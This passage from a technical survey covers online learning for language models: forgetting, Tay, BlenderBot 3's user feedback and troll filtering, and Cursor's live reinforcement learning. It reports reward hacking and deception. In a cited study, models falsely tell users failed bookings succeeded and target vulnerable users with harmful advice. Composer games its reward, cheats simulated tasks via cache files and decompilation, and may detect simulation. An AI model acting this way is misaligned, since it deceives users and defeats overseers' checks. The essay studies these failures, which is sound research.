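Kuaishou saw a side effect of this kind when it added reinforcement learning to OneRec. The share of generated IDs that matched a real video fell below 50%. According to its engineers, when training makes a low-reward video less likely, most of the probability moves to the output that was already most likely, which leaves some other real videos no more likely than meaningless combinations of tokens.

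They tried to fix this by rewarding valid IDs. When they applied the reward only to the five most likely of 128 suggestions, those five were soon always valid, but the share of valid IDs among all 128 rose and then fell. When they applied it to five suggestions chosen at random instead, the overall share rose to 95%.

*A Deafening Silence* (2026) attributes much of the forgetting in language models to the output embeddings of tokens that are rare or absent in the new data. An absent token's label is always 0, so its gradient pushes its probability down at every step. These gradients are tiny, but Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each one by its typical recent size, so the resulting steps are full-sized. By contrast, a video that is absent from the new data has a gradient of exactly zero in an ordinary embedding table.

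A small change to the optimiser prevented 39–68% of the forgetting in models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Repairing the embeddings after training recovered less than 5% of it, so developers have to prevent the damage during training. Recommenders may be especially prone to this forgetting, because ordinary words rarely appear in answers made of item tokens.

### Updating only a few memory slots

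In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues at Meta (2025) tried to give a language model something more like an embedding table. They replaced the feed-forward part of one layer in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of a million slots, each holding a learned list of numbers. Each token looks up at most 128 slots.

Updating every slot that a new fact used still caused forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The researchers therefore gave each slot a score:

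score = (slot's share of lookups in this batch) × log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, here 1,000, and n is the number of those batches that used the slot. If all 1,000 did, the logarithm is zero and the slot can't score above zero. If only nine did, the logarithm is 4.6. Training changed only the 500 highest-scoring slots and left the rest of the model frozen.

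In the main test, the researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, each in a batch of paraphrases, and then measured how well it answered questions from a different dataset, Natural Questions. They compared their method, sparse memory updates, with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, and with LoRA, the low-rank method that ByteDance's LiveUpdate applies to embedding tables. Scores on Natural Questions fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory updates, and the model learned the new facts at least as well with sparse updates as with the other methods. In a second test, on 1,824 Wikipedia passages, the model could learn equally well with all three methods, but it again forgot much less with sparse updates.

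These percentages are relative to a low starting score. The ordinary model seems to have scored about 0.14 out of 1 on Natural Questions, so a fall of 89% leaves about 0.015. The memory model was also a different model and started with a better score. But fully fine-tuning it caused much worse forgetting than the sparse updates did, so the choice of slots clearly mattered.

LoRA is less selective in a language model than in LiveUpdate, where each item has its own row in the correction. Goyal and colleagues explain that LoRA's correction to a language model's layer applies to every token. LoRA can also limit what the model learns. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that LoRA, even with larger corrections, learned less than full fine-tuning when models trained on billions of tokens of code or mathematics.

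Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the learning of facts, which a developer could also store in a searchable database, and that they still need to try larger models and harder tasks. Months of updates could also overwrite what the model learned earlier, because the scores protect only the slots it often uses for ordinary text. At 500 slots per update, new facts would have to start sharing the million slots with earlier facts after at most 2,000 updates. The researchers suggest no remedy, though they could presumably add recently learned material to the sample of ordinary text.

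Goyal and colleagues added such memories to an existing model with half a billion parameters. Replacing the layers damaged the model at first, so they had to retrain the memories on general instructions before teaching the model anything new.

### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared two ways of training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve math problems, answer chemistry questions and use software tools. Supervised tuning trains the model to copy example answers. Reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping existing abilities. At similar scores on the new task, reinforcement learning left performance on tests of existing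 abilities almost unchanged, while supervised tuning lowered it substantially.

Their explanation is that a task often has many correct answers, and reinforcement learning favours those the model is already likely to give. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which adds up p log(p/q) over all possible answers, where p is an answer's original probability and q its new one.

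Suppose a model gives answer A 80% of the time, B 10% and C 10%, and only A and B are correct. Reinforcement learning might change these to 88%, 11% and 1%, a divergence of 0.14. If the example answers all use B, supervised tuning might change them to 1%, 98% and 1%, a divergence of 3.5. Both methods make the model right 99% of the time, but supervised tuning changes it far more.

This divergence, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. The distance the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less well. In the image experiment, supervised tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the model's original predictions. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore seems to come from staying close to the original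 model rather than from the method itself.

Shenfeld and colleagues did not test the largest models, and they taught each model only one new task. They also did not test reinforcement learning on answers from an older version of the model, which a product may have to use if it learns from delayed reactions.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation and financial charts, and found that standard reinforcement learning caused catastrophic forgetting. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the old model, but they measure the distance on the current task. Luo and colleagues argue that this protects earlier abilities only if the old and new tasks are similar. Chatbot requests may overlap more from week to week than these five tasks do, which would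 make the penalty more useful, but it would still do little to protect the model's ability to handle rare kinds of request.

The strongest challenge to the 2025 result is *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, November 2026), which argues that supervised tuning looks bad largely because researchers choose the settings that score highest on the new task. Joshi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools and compared two settings. The one with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the new task, a difference of one test question out of 97, but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities.

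Joshi and colleagues also tested self-distillation, which Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* as a way to learn several skills in a row. The model generates its own answers, and a copy of the model that has seen an example answer corrects them. Joshi and colleagues taught a model chemistry and then tool use. With gentler settings for the second task, ordinary supervised tuning retained the chemistry about as well as self-distillation. Self-distillation worked across a wider range of settings, but it too could cause severe forgetting if the researchers chose the settings by looking only at results on the new task.

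This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding about divergence, because gentler training probably also keeps the model closer to its original predictions. *RL's Razor* had compared the best trade-offs over many settings, so the disagreement may depend on which settings each group tried. Testing old abilities can help developers choose a learning rate, since a small gain on new data can come with a large loss elsewhere.

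The experiment covered only two tasks, with two passes through the data for each. Cursor updates all the weights of its coding model, Composer, several times a day. If each of five daily updates lowered the model's score on some older ability by 0.01 points, comparing the model before and after any one update would not detect the loss, but the losses could add up to 4.5 points in three months.

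## Chatbots trained on feedback from the public

A language model that trains on users' reactions can also learn from people who want it to behave badly. The usual example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016. It soon began posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within 16 hours.

### What Microsoft disclosed about Tay

Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called Tay an experiment in real-time machine learning, and people still cite it as a model that users corrupted by training it. Microsoft wrote on its website that it had built Tay from cleaned and filtered public data. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", and Peter Lee of Microsoft Research apologised the next day. These statements from Microsoft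 do not establish whether users' messages changed any of Tay's weights.

Much of the abuse required no learning, because Tay would post whatever a user wrote after "repeat after me". Zeus News reports that many of the nastiest of Tay's more than 96,000 tweets copied users, but gives no count. Tay posted other tweets without being asked to repeat them. A news report in the AI Incident Database quotes two such replies about Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, one calling her a hero and the other denying that she was a woman.

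Even these replies are weak evidence about weight updates. Tay may have stored users' sentences and reused them, which would be memory rather than training. MIT Technology Review (2016) describes a system that worked users' text into its replies and tweets, and expresses doubt that "learning" is the right word for this. The two opposite opinions of Jenner could have come from different users, but a model with fixed weights can also give different answers at random. Tay does show how quickly people will attack a public chatbot.

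### Feedback on BlenderBot 3

Meta's attempt is much better documented. In August 2022 it opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, to adults in the United States, and told them it would use their conversations to improve the chatbot. Users could give any message a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs down they could pick a reason, such as "off topic" or "nonsensical", and write a comment. Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports 70,000 conversations in the first few days, with feedback from a quarter of participants. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) gives later totals of 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback.

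Xu and colleagues studied the conversations from the first three and a half months. They counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of the user's messages, a threshold they admit is fairly arbitrary. By this measure, about 30% of participants were hostile or were testing the bot's limits. Paid crowdworkers rated 75% of users' messages as good in ordinary conversations and 46% in adversarial ones. They rated more of the bot's messages as good, 86% in ordinary conversations and 77% in adversarial ones.

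The amount of hostility also depended on publicity. Users whom Meta recruited through an advertisement for a small trial were much less hostile than those who came after the launch had been in the news. A filter tuned during a quiet trial may therefore not suit the users who arrive later.

To check how reliable the thumbs were, the researchers had crowdworkers rate some of the same messages independently of the users' feedback. The crowdworkers approved of 82.5% of the bot's messages that had no feedback and 89.7% of those with a thumbs up, so a thumbs up added little information. A thumbs down added more, but the crowdworkers still approved of 53% of the messages that users had marked as nonsensical and 46% of those marked as inappropriate. The crowdworkers may have been wrong in some of these cases, since only the user knew what he or she wanted from the conversation.

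### Finding the trolls

Meta researchers Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested several filters meant to keep honest feedback and drop the rest, in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They used a small artificial dataset in which they knew who was lying. Each simulated user supplied about ten messages, labelled safe or unsafe. Half the users were honest, and the other half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time in the main test.

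The filters split the data into parts. For each part, a classifier trains on the other parts and predicts the labels, and the filter compares these predictions with the users' labels. It can then remove the examples where the two differ, remove every example from users whose labels differ too often, or do both. This only works if most labels are right, because with 50% wrong the classifier would have nothing to learn from. In the main test, 40% were wrong.

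The table shows the percentage error rate of a classifier trained on the remaining data. In the last column, the trolls submitted only offensive text that was hard to recognise and always marked it as safe.

| Filter | Trolls usually give the wrong label | Trolls mark everything safe | Trolls submit only disguised abuse, marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 21 | 21 |
| Remove disputed examples | 19 | 20 | 31 |
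| Remove suspicious users | 23 | 20 | 38 |
| Remove both | 12 | 10 | 28 |
| Perfect filter | 8 | 6 | 5 |

Removing both worked best against the first two kinds of troll, because someone who lies once usually lies again. In the main test it caught 83% of the bad examples, but nearly half of the examples it removed were good. Against disguised abuse, none of the filters in the table was better than no filter, and removing suspicious users nearly doubled the error rate. The data contained no correctly labelled examples of such text, so the classifier could not learn that it was offensive.

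A gentler method scores each example by combining the evidence about it with the evidence about its author:

score = α × (trust in this example) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the user's other examples)

With α at 0.5, an example with a trust of 0.6 scores 0.75 if the user's other examples average 0.9, but only 0.4 if they average 0.2. Ju and colleagues tried this method on 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3, using a safety classifier to measure trust. The method identified low-quality messages better than judging each one separately. The test covered what people wrote to the bot, not whether their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were honest. Xu and colleagues found that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations seemed genuine, so people who are rude to a chatbot may still rate it fairly.

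### What BlenderBot 3 gained from its users

Xu and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether people would rate a message as good. Trained on 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the public, it was right 80.7% of the time. Filtering out suspicious users raised this to 82.0%. With 23,000 labels from crowdworkers it reached 88.8%, and with both sources 89.2%. The comparison favours the crowdworkers, because other crowdworkers' labels served as the correct answers. Even so, the public's feedback added little to the smaller set of labels Meta had paid for.

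The researchers used the reward model mainly to label the messages that nobody had rated, which were the great majority. They then trained the chatbot in the usual way to make good messages more likely. For bad messages, they used the Cringe loss, which compares each token with another likely token from the model's own predictions and trains the model to favor the alternative. They also discarded good ratings from users who had written unsafe messages.

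The researchers compared ways of using the data on a smaller version of the bot with 3 billion parameters. Training it to copy users' messages made it worse. Training directly on the public's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings raised its score from 83.3% to 85.1%, and using a reward model built from those ratings to label all the data raised it to 89.5%. The full reward model, which included crowdworkers' labels and safety data, raised it to 90.4%. But the full reward model was also used to calculate these scores, which makes this a generous test. Measured by overlap with answers written by experts, the reward model built from the public's ratings produced only about a quarter of the full model's gain.

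Meta retrained the large chatbot in three rounds. After each round, the updated chatbot generated new replies for the reward model to label. The reward model missed some faults, such as repeated phrases and missing punctuation, so the researchers added simple rules to catch them from the second round on. All three rounds used the same stored conversations, so the public's reactions to one round could not influence the next. This made the process much closer to batch training than to the continuous updates of a ranking model.

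Crowdworkers rated 85.3% of the original bot's replies as good, then 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% after the three rounds. The test used only conversations that were safe up to that point, so these figures don't cover the hostile ones. When Meta released the final version, called BlenderBot 3x, users gave a thumbs up to 3.47% of its messages and a thumbs down to 1.40%, compared with 2.12% and 1.63% for the original. They marked slightly more of its messages as nonsensical or repetitive, but these counts were very small. The improvement with real users is probably genuine, but less impressive than the crowdworkers' ratings suggest.

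Training on general approval did not make the bot safer. In the most hostile conversations, the small version gave a safe reply 64% of the time before this training and 60% after it. Punishing unsafe replies taught the model what to avoid but not what to write instead, and the model often became incoherent. A thumbs down has the same limit, since it shows a developer only that something was wrong. When the researchers taught the bot a stock reply that changed the subject, it was safe more than 99% of the time, but it also changed the subject in harmless conversations. They solved this by varying the stock reply and adding examples of harmless conversations in which the reply was wrong. The bot was then still safe more than 99% of the time, and the reward model's scores showed no loss of quality.

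### When users approve of harmful answers

Trolls give feedback they know to be false, but users can also sincerely approve of answers that are bad for them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this second problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, another language model estimated how those users would rate its answers, and the researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations. They used a training method called KTO, which needs only single answers marked good or bad, like the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give chatbots. They repeated the cycle with each new version until ratings stopped rising.

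The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In conversations resembling therapy, it encouraged drug use or violence when users wanted it to. On political questions, it agreed with extreme views. In another setting, it had to book trips with a tool that always failed. It learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because they could not see the error and would have given a failed booking a bad rating.

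At first, all the simulated users rewarded such answers, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers made most of them prefer good advice and left a small minority who could be won over with bad advice. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The background information often implied that these users were gullible, but the model also learned to target them without such hints.

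Ranking models also learn to behave differently for different users, which is usually their purpose. In a chatbot, the danger is that the averages look fine even when some users are being harmed. If the model gave harmful advice to every vulnerable user and nobody else, an engineer who read 100 random conversations would find about two bad ones, and 13% of the time would find none. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original, because their questions didn't contain the cues that triggered the behaviour.

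Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of safeguard. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the total. But it improved the model's results on the standard tests, so a developer could easily have concluded that the problem was solved.

The second was to have GPT-4o-mini, a model from OpenAI, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of it worked well in every setting. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about the result but started talking users out of booking, for instance by mentioning bad weather at the destination. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the model still learned to be openly harmful from the borderline cases that were left. The same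 filter could detect the finished model's harmful behaviour in these two settings, so checking a trained model's answers to real users may work better than filtering the training data.

This result is early, and the users were simulated. The researchers decided in advance that some users would reward harmful answers, so the experiment can't show how many real people do. They also call one of their settings, in which users asked for advice about a risky choice, unrealistic. The models were small, with up to 27 billion parameters, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns, because training on longer ones was too unstable to produce clearly worse behaviour. The experiment does show that this kind of training can find a small group whose approval is easy to win, much as a feed trained on engagement finds the posts that make people angry. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*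 (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that the company began withdrawing on April 28, 2025, because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. A new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was probably part of the cause.

### Suspicious clicks and suspicious text

Advertising platforms have dealt with dishonest feedback for much longer than chatbot developers have. In click fraud, someone clicks on ads they have no interest in, for example to earn money for the website showing them or to use up a competitor's budget. Unless the platform removes these clicks, the ranking model learns from them as if they were real. A fraudulent click looks like any other, so a filter has to use context, such as which account the click came from and whether that account clicks unusually often. Advertisers also help detect fraud, because they notice when they pay for clicks that never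 lead to a sale.

Much of this carries over to thumbs up and thumbs down, which also contain almost no information of their own. The user-level filters that Ju and colleagues tested are a close equivalent. But those filters had about ten examples from each user, and real users may leave fewer. In the BlenderBot 3 data, conversations with any reactions averaged two or three. A false thumbs up can also do wider damage than a false click, because nearly all of a language model's weights are dense.

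Free text, unlike a click, can be filtered by its content. A classifier can detect insults and threats, and a user who writes many of them may deserve less trust. But filtering free text also requires judging whether the user is right. Suppose a chatbot gives an out-of-date rule about pensions and one user corrects it. The correction disagrees with the model and with everyone who accepted the old answer, so a filter that looks for disagreement may well discard the feedback the developer needs most. Ju and colleagues' filters had a mild form of this problem. When every user was honest, removing disputed examples or suspicious users raised the error rate from 4% to 5% or 6%. Click filters mostly avoid the problem because they only have to detect whether a click was sincere.

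A sincere thumbs up may reward a bad answer, whereas a sincere click is by definition a correct label for a model that predicts clicks. No test for fraud would catch the vulnerable users in Williams and colleagues' simulation, because their ratings are sincere. A filter might identify them by comparing all of a user's ratings with an independent judge's, but it would then have to discard all of their feedback, including reasonable complaints.

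The easiest part of click filtering to apply to chatbots is a limit on how much any one person's feedback counts, because it requires no judgement about content. It works for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or written comments. MIT Technology Review mentioned a similar fix to stop Tay from learning from a single user. The limit is less effective if one person controls many accounts, and finding those accounts takes time. Meta had months to study its users before it retrained BlenderBot 3, but a developer who updates a model several times a day has to decide whom to trust within hours, when many users have left only one or two reactions.

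## Cursor: coding models updated from their users several times a day

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has twice described training a language model on user reactions that were only hours old. In September 2025 it wrote about Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, and in late March 2026 about Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. Cursor relies mostly on what users do with the code, not on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Few programmers would accept code they don't want in order to mislead a model, so these reactions probably reflect what users want more accurately than a chatbot's ratings do. Neither account mentions filtering out users who do try to mislead the model.

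### When a suggestion is worth showing

Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, and the user accepts its suggestion by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions distract people, and the code so far doesn't always show what the user will do next, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

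A separate model can make that decision. Parth Thakkar examined GitHub Copilot, a rival product, in 2022 and found a logistic regression with 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. The regression was in effect a tiny ranking model with one candidate to score. Cursor's engineers wanted to use what the language model had already learned about code, so they trained Tab itself to hold back bad suggestions.

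In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, showing the suggestion earns on average:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only if p is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward shows a suggestion above that threshold and nothing below it. For a threshold of 40%, the rewards would be 0.6 and −0.4. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

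Tab never has to output p, because its decision depends only on whether p is above or below 25%. It therefore has no predicted rate to calibrate, whereas an ad auction needs one to set prices.

### Learning from a key press

Training can't compute a gradient through a person's decision to press a key. Policy gradient methods avoid the problem by letting the model choose partly at random and then making each choice more or less likely according to the reward it earned. If π(a|s) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, and R is the reward, then:

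gradient of average reward = average of R × (gradient of log π(a|s))

Take only the decision to show a suggestion or not, and suppose the model shows it with probability q, computed from a score as in logistic regression. Showing nothing earns 0 and so has no effect on the update. Averaged over many users, the gradient for the score is:

q(1 − q)(p − 0.25)

With q at 50%, this is 0.0375 when the acceptance chance is 40%, so the model becomes more likely to show such suggestions. When the acceptance chance is 10%, it is −0.0375, so the model becomes less likely to show them.

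Because of the factor q(1 − q), the gradient is about 25 times smaller when the model shows a kind of suggestion 1% of the time than when it shows it 50% of the time. If the model dropped those suggestions by mistake, it will be slow to bring them back. Advertising systems have a similar problem when a good ad disappears after a few unlucky impressions.

The formula averages over the choices of the model being trained, so the method needs on-policy data. After an update, the logged reactions are to the previous version's suggestions. The log may contain thousands of rejections of suggestions that the new version no longer makes, and no reactions to their replacements. Engineers could reweight the old data, as Bing's did, but the weights become very noisy when the output is many tokens long. Cursor instead sends the new version to users and collects new reactions. In September 2025 each round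 took 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 updates a day, with 25 to 33 million requests between updates.

Ranking models need fresh data mainly because users' behaviour changes. Tab would need it even if programmers' habits stayed the same for years, because the model itself changes.

### Fewer suggestions, about as many accepted

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes on the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed:

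0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01

Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30. If the new one makes 79 and users accept about 30, rejected suggestions fall from 70 to 49. Programmers are therefore interrupted less, which they may well value, but the figures don't show that Tab now does more of their work.

In principle, a filter could achieve almost the same result by hiding 21% of the old model's suggestions, if users would have rejected all of those. The accept rate would then rise by 27% (1/0.79 = 1.27). No real filter is that accurate, so probably either the new model's suggestions were also better or people accept suggestions more readily when fewer interrupt them.

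Jackson and colleagues don't report how many users the comparison covered, how long it lasted or what else had changed between the two models. They also didn't compare the new model with one trained on stored reactions, so we can't tell how much the two-hour cycle contributed.

GitHub got similar figures in November 2025 without training on live reactions. Its engineers recorded the editing sessions of volunteers inside the company to train the model behind Copilot's "next edit suggestions". They then applied reinforcement learning with a large reasoning model as the grader, and used live A/B tests only to choose which version to release. The last column of the table is the product of the other two changes.

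| Release (2025) | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The table shows that a company can reduce suggestions and raise the acceptance rate with a model it replaces three times a year. It can't show which method is better, because the products and users differ. But GitHub's process was difficult too, as nearly thirty candidate models failed to beat the May version over the summer.

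Acceptance is also an incomplete measure, because a user can accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that with another Copilot model, users accepted and kept 20% more characters, and the acceptance rate was 12% higher. Cursor published no figure for how much accepted text Tab users kept.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), most of Composer's training takes place in simulation. The engineers started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot, and trained it further on code. They then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in copies of the Cursor environment.

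Cursor then trains the model on real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, turns the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs a set of tests on the new checkpoint and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The main test, CursorBench, consists of tasks from Cursor engineers' own work, half of which require changing at least 181 lines of code.

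This is a more thorough check than the quickest of Meta's release procedures, but it can't detect small drops in performance. For example, if a model solves 61% of the tasks in a 1,000-task test, its score has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many checkpoints have failed the tests, and they don't mention trying a new checkpoint on a small share of users first.

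A language model's dense parameters don't rule out frequent delivery. Fireworks runs the model for Cursor. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview from spring 2026, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks explains that many of the weights don't change in a single training step, so sending only the differences can take a twentieth of the bandwidth of sending the whole terabyte. Transfers usually take less than a minute, and the servers pause for perhaps 30 seconds to load the new weights. Meta's QuickUpdate left some changes out to save bandwidth, but this method reproduces the new model exactly. Cursor uses it for both simulated training and live updates.

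The harder problem is that each session provides little information. In simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and training compares the attempts with one another. A real user's request produces just one attempt. Suppose half of all requests are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, many attempts at an easy task would show that a success is only 0.1 above that task's average. With one attempt, the only available comparison may be the overall average of 0.5, which puts the same success 0.5 above average. Such errors cancel out over enough data, but they add a lot of noise, so each update needs a very large batch.

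Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, calls live training "pretty inefficient" in the same interview. Chips sit idle while the company waits for users to react to the latest version. The model also has to be good before live training can begin, because people won't use a bad one and so won't produce any feedback.

Longer tasks will lengthen the wait for users' reactions. In March 2026, users usually reacted within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours, which would bring fewer but clearer reactions, since users would judge a finished result. Cassano was trying to shorten the cycle to make training more stable, but expected to have to lengthen it again later as tasks grew longer.

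### What the live test measured

Jackson and colleagues report that in an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the version before Composer 2, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The test ran in "Auto", the setting in which Cursor picks the model for the user.

The post leaves out the number of users, the length of the test and any margin of error. It also doesn't explain how long an edit had to survive, how Cursor recognised a dissatisfied message, or how many live updates separated the two versions. The 2.28% increase in surviving edits could be relative or in percentage points. If 80% of edits survived before, the new rate would be 81.8% in the first case and 82.3% in the second.

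More importantly, a model can raise the share of surviving edits by making fewer risky ones. Suppose that 90 of 100 edits are ordinary and 85% of them survive, while the other 10 are risky and 45% of them survive. The overall survival rate is 81%. If the model withholds half of the risky edits, the rate rises to 82.9%, a relative gain of 2.3%, even though its code is no better. Cursor didn't publish the number of edits in this test. The fall in dissatisfied messages makes this explanation less likely, but it remains a serious possibility because Composer once learned to avoid risky edits.

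### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are short instructions in a fixed format. Cursor originally threw away training examples that contained an invalid call, so an invalid call could never earn a negative reward.

Suppose a success earns a reward of 1, a failure −1, and a broken call 0. On a hard task with a 20% chance of success, a proper attempt earns −0.6 on average, so a broken call is the better choice. The broken calls were left out of training, so they can't have been rewarded directly. But each failed attempt made proper attempts at such tasks less likely. Since the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, other outputs, including broken calls, became more likely. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer made broken calls deliberately, though the arithmetic explains them without any intention.

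Tab's reward deliberately includes the same incentive, since showing nothing is supposed to be better than showing a bad suggestion. In Composer, the incentive arose accidentally from data processing. This was the reverse of the fault at Facebook, which would have counted missing clicks as rejections. Discarding the examples would also have made the remaining data look better by removing some of the worst sessions. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls and treating them as negative examples. The engineers don't report how they discovered the problem.

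In the other case, Composer learned to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Clarifying questions are often useful because many requests are ambiguous, so a reviewer reading a few sessions might not have noticed anything wrong.

Under a rule like Tab's, the model would ask questions only when an edit's chance of success was below some threshold, and the share of responses with edits would settle at a new level. According to Jackson and colleagues, a quirk in Composer's reward, which they don't explain, kept the incentive from ever reversing, so the share would have kept falling steeply without intervention. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward until the share stabilized. They don't publish the new reward, so outsiders can't check whether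 it removed the incentive or only offset it with another.

### Whether real users are harder to fool

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit a flaw in any step between the user's screen and the reward. But they argue that live training also makes hacking harder to get away with. A model that cheats in simulation just gets a higher score, while real users want working code, so each attempted hack helps reveal a flaw in the training system.

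Cursor's own examples don't support this very well. Broken tool calls may have annoyed users, but the pipeline discarded the sessions that contained them, so that annoyance never affected the reward. Cursor found the needless questions through its own monitoring. The argument also holds only if the reward "truly captures what users want", and both hacks worked because it didn't.

Engineers also sometimes catch cheating in simulation. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes tasks in which engineers removed a feature from a program and asked the model to rebuild it. In one case the model found traces of the deleted code in a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a program, to reconstruct an interface. Monitoring tools caught both. During Composer 2's simulated training, engineers had also noticed the model writing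 long chains of reasoning in code comments, and had added rewards to correct such habits.

Cassano gives a better argument for training with real users. He says the model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment, and then tries tricks that have earned rewards there. Live training takes place where people use the model, so a trick that works only in the simulation earns no reward. Simulating the programmer is also much harder than simulating the computer.

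Even so, users can judge only what they notice, as in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment. Programmers can run the code to see whether it works, but a security hole may stay hidden for months, and Composer's feedback usually arrives within an hour. An edit can also stay in the code because nobody has read it. User feedback is therefore probably good at catching code that obviously fails but poor at catching code that only looks right. Users also have to put up with each hack until the engineers find it.

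### What Cursor has published since

In the spring 2026 interview, recorded a few weeks after Composer 2 launched, Cassano confirmed that Cursor was still releasing live-trained versions every few hours. Cursor's later announcements give no further evidence of this. The May account of Composer 2.5 describes using 25 times as many simulated tasks as for Composer 2 but doesn't mention real-time training.

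Cursor does describe a more precise way to correct bad tool calls. In a session with hundreds of calls, one request for a tool that doesn't exist hardly affects the final reward. The engineers therefore insert a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and record the model's new probabilities for the next tokens. They then train the model to produce those probabilities without the hint, for that turn only. The same method could presumably use a real user's complaint about one step as the hint, but Cursor doesn't report trying this.

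Cursor then began training models with SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) quotes Cursor's July 8 announcement. According to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, Grok 4.5's training data included trillions of tokens of interactions between programmers and agents. Training on such data before a release differs from updating a released model every five hours.

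In August 2026, Cursor announced that SpaceX had completed its acquisition of the company. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (August 12, 2026) describes training with model-generated data, example solutions and reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, but doesn't mention live feedback. On November 4, the models menu on Cursor's homepage, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok but not Composer. The last public record of live updates at Cursor is from spring 2026, and it is not known whether they continue.

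### An open copy of the method

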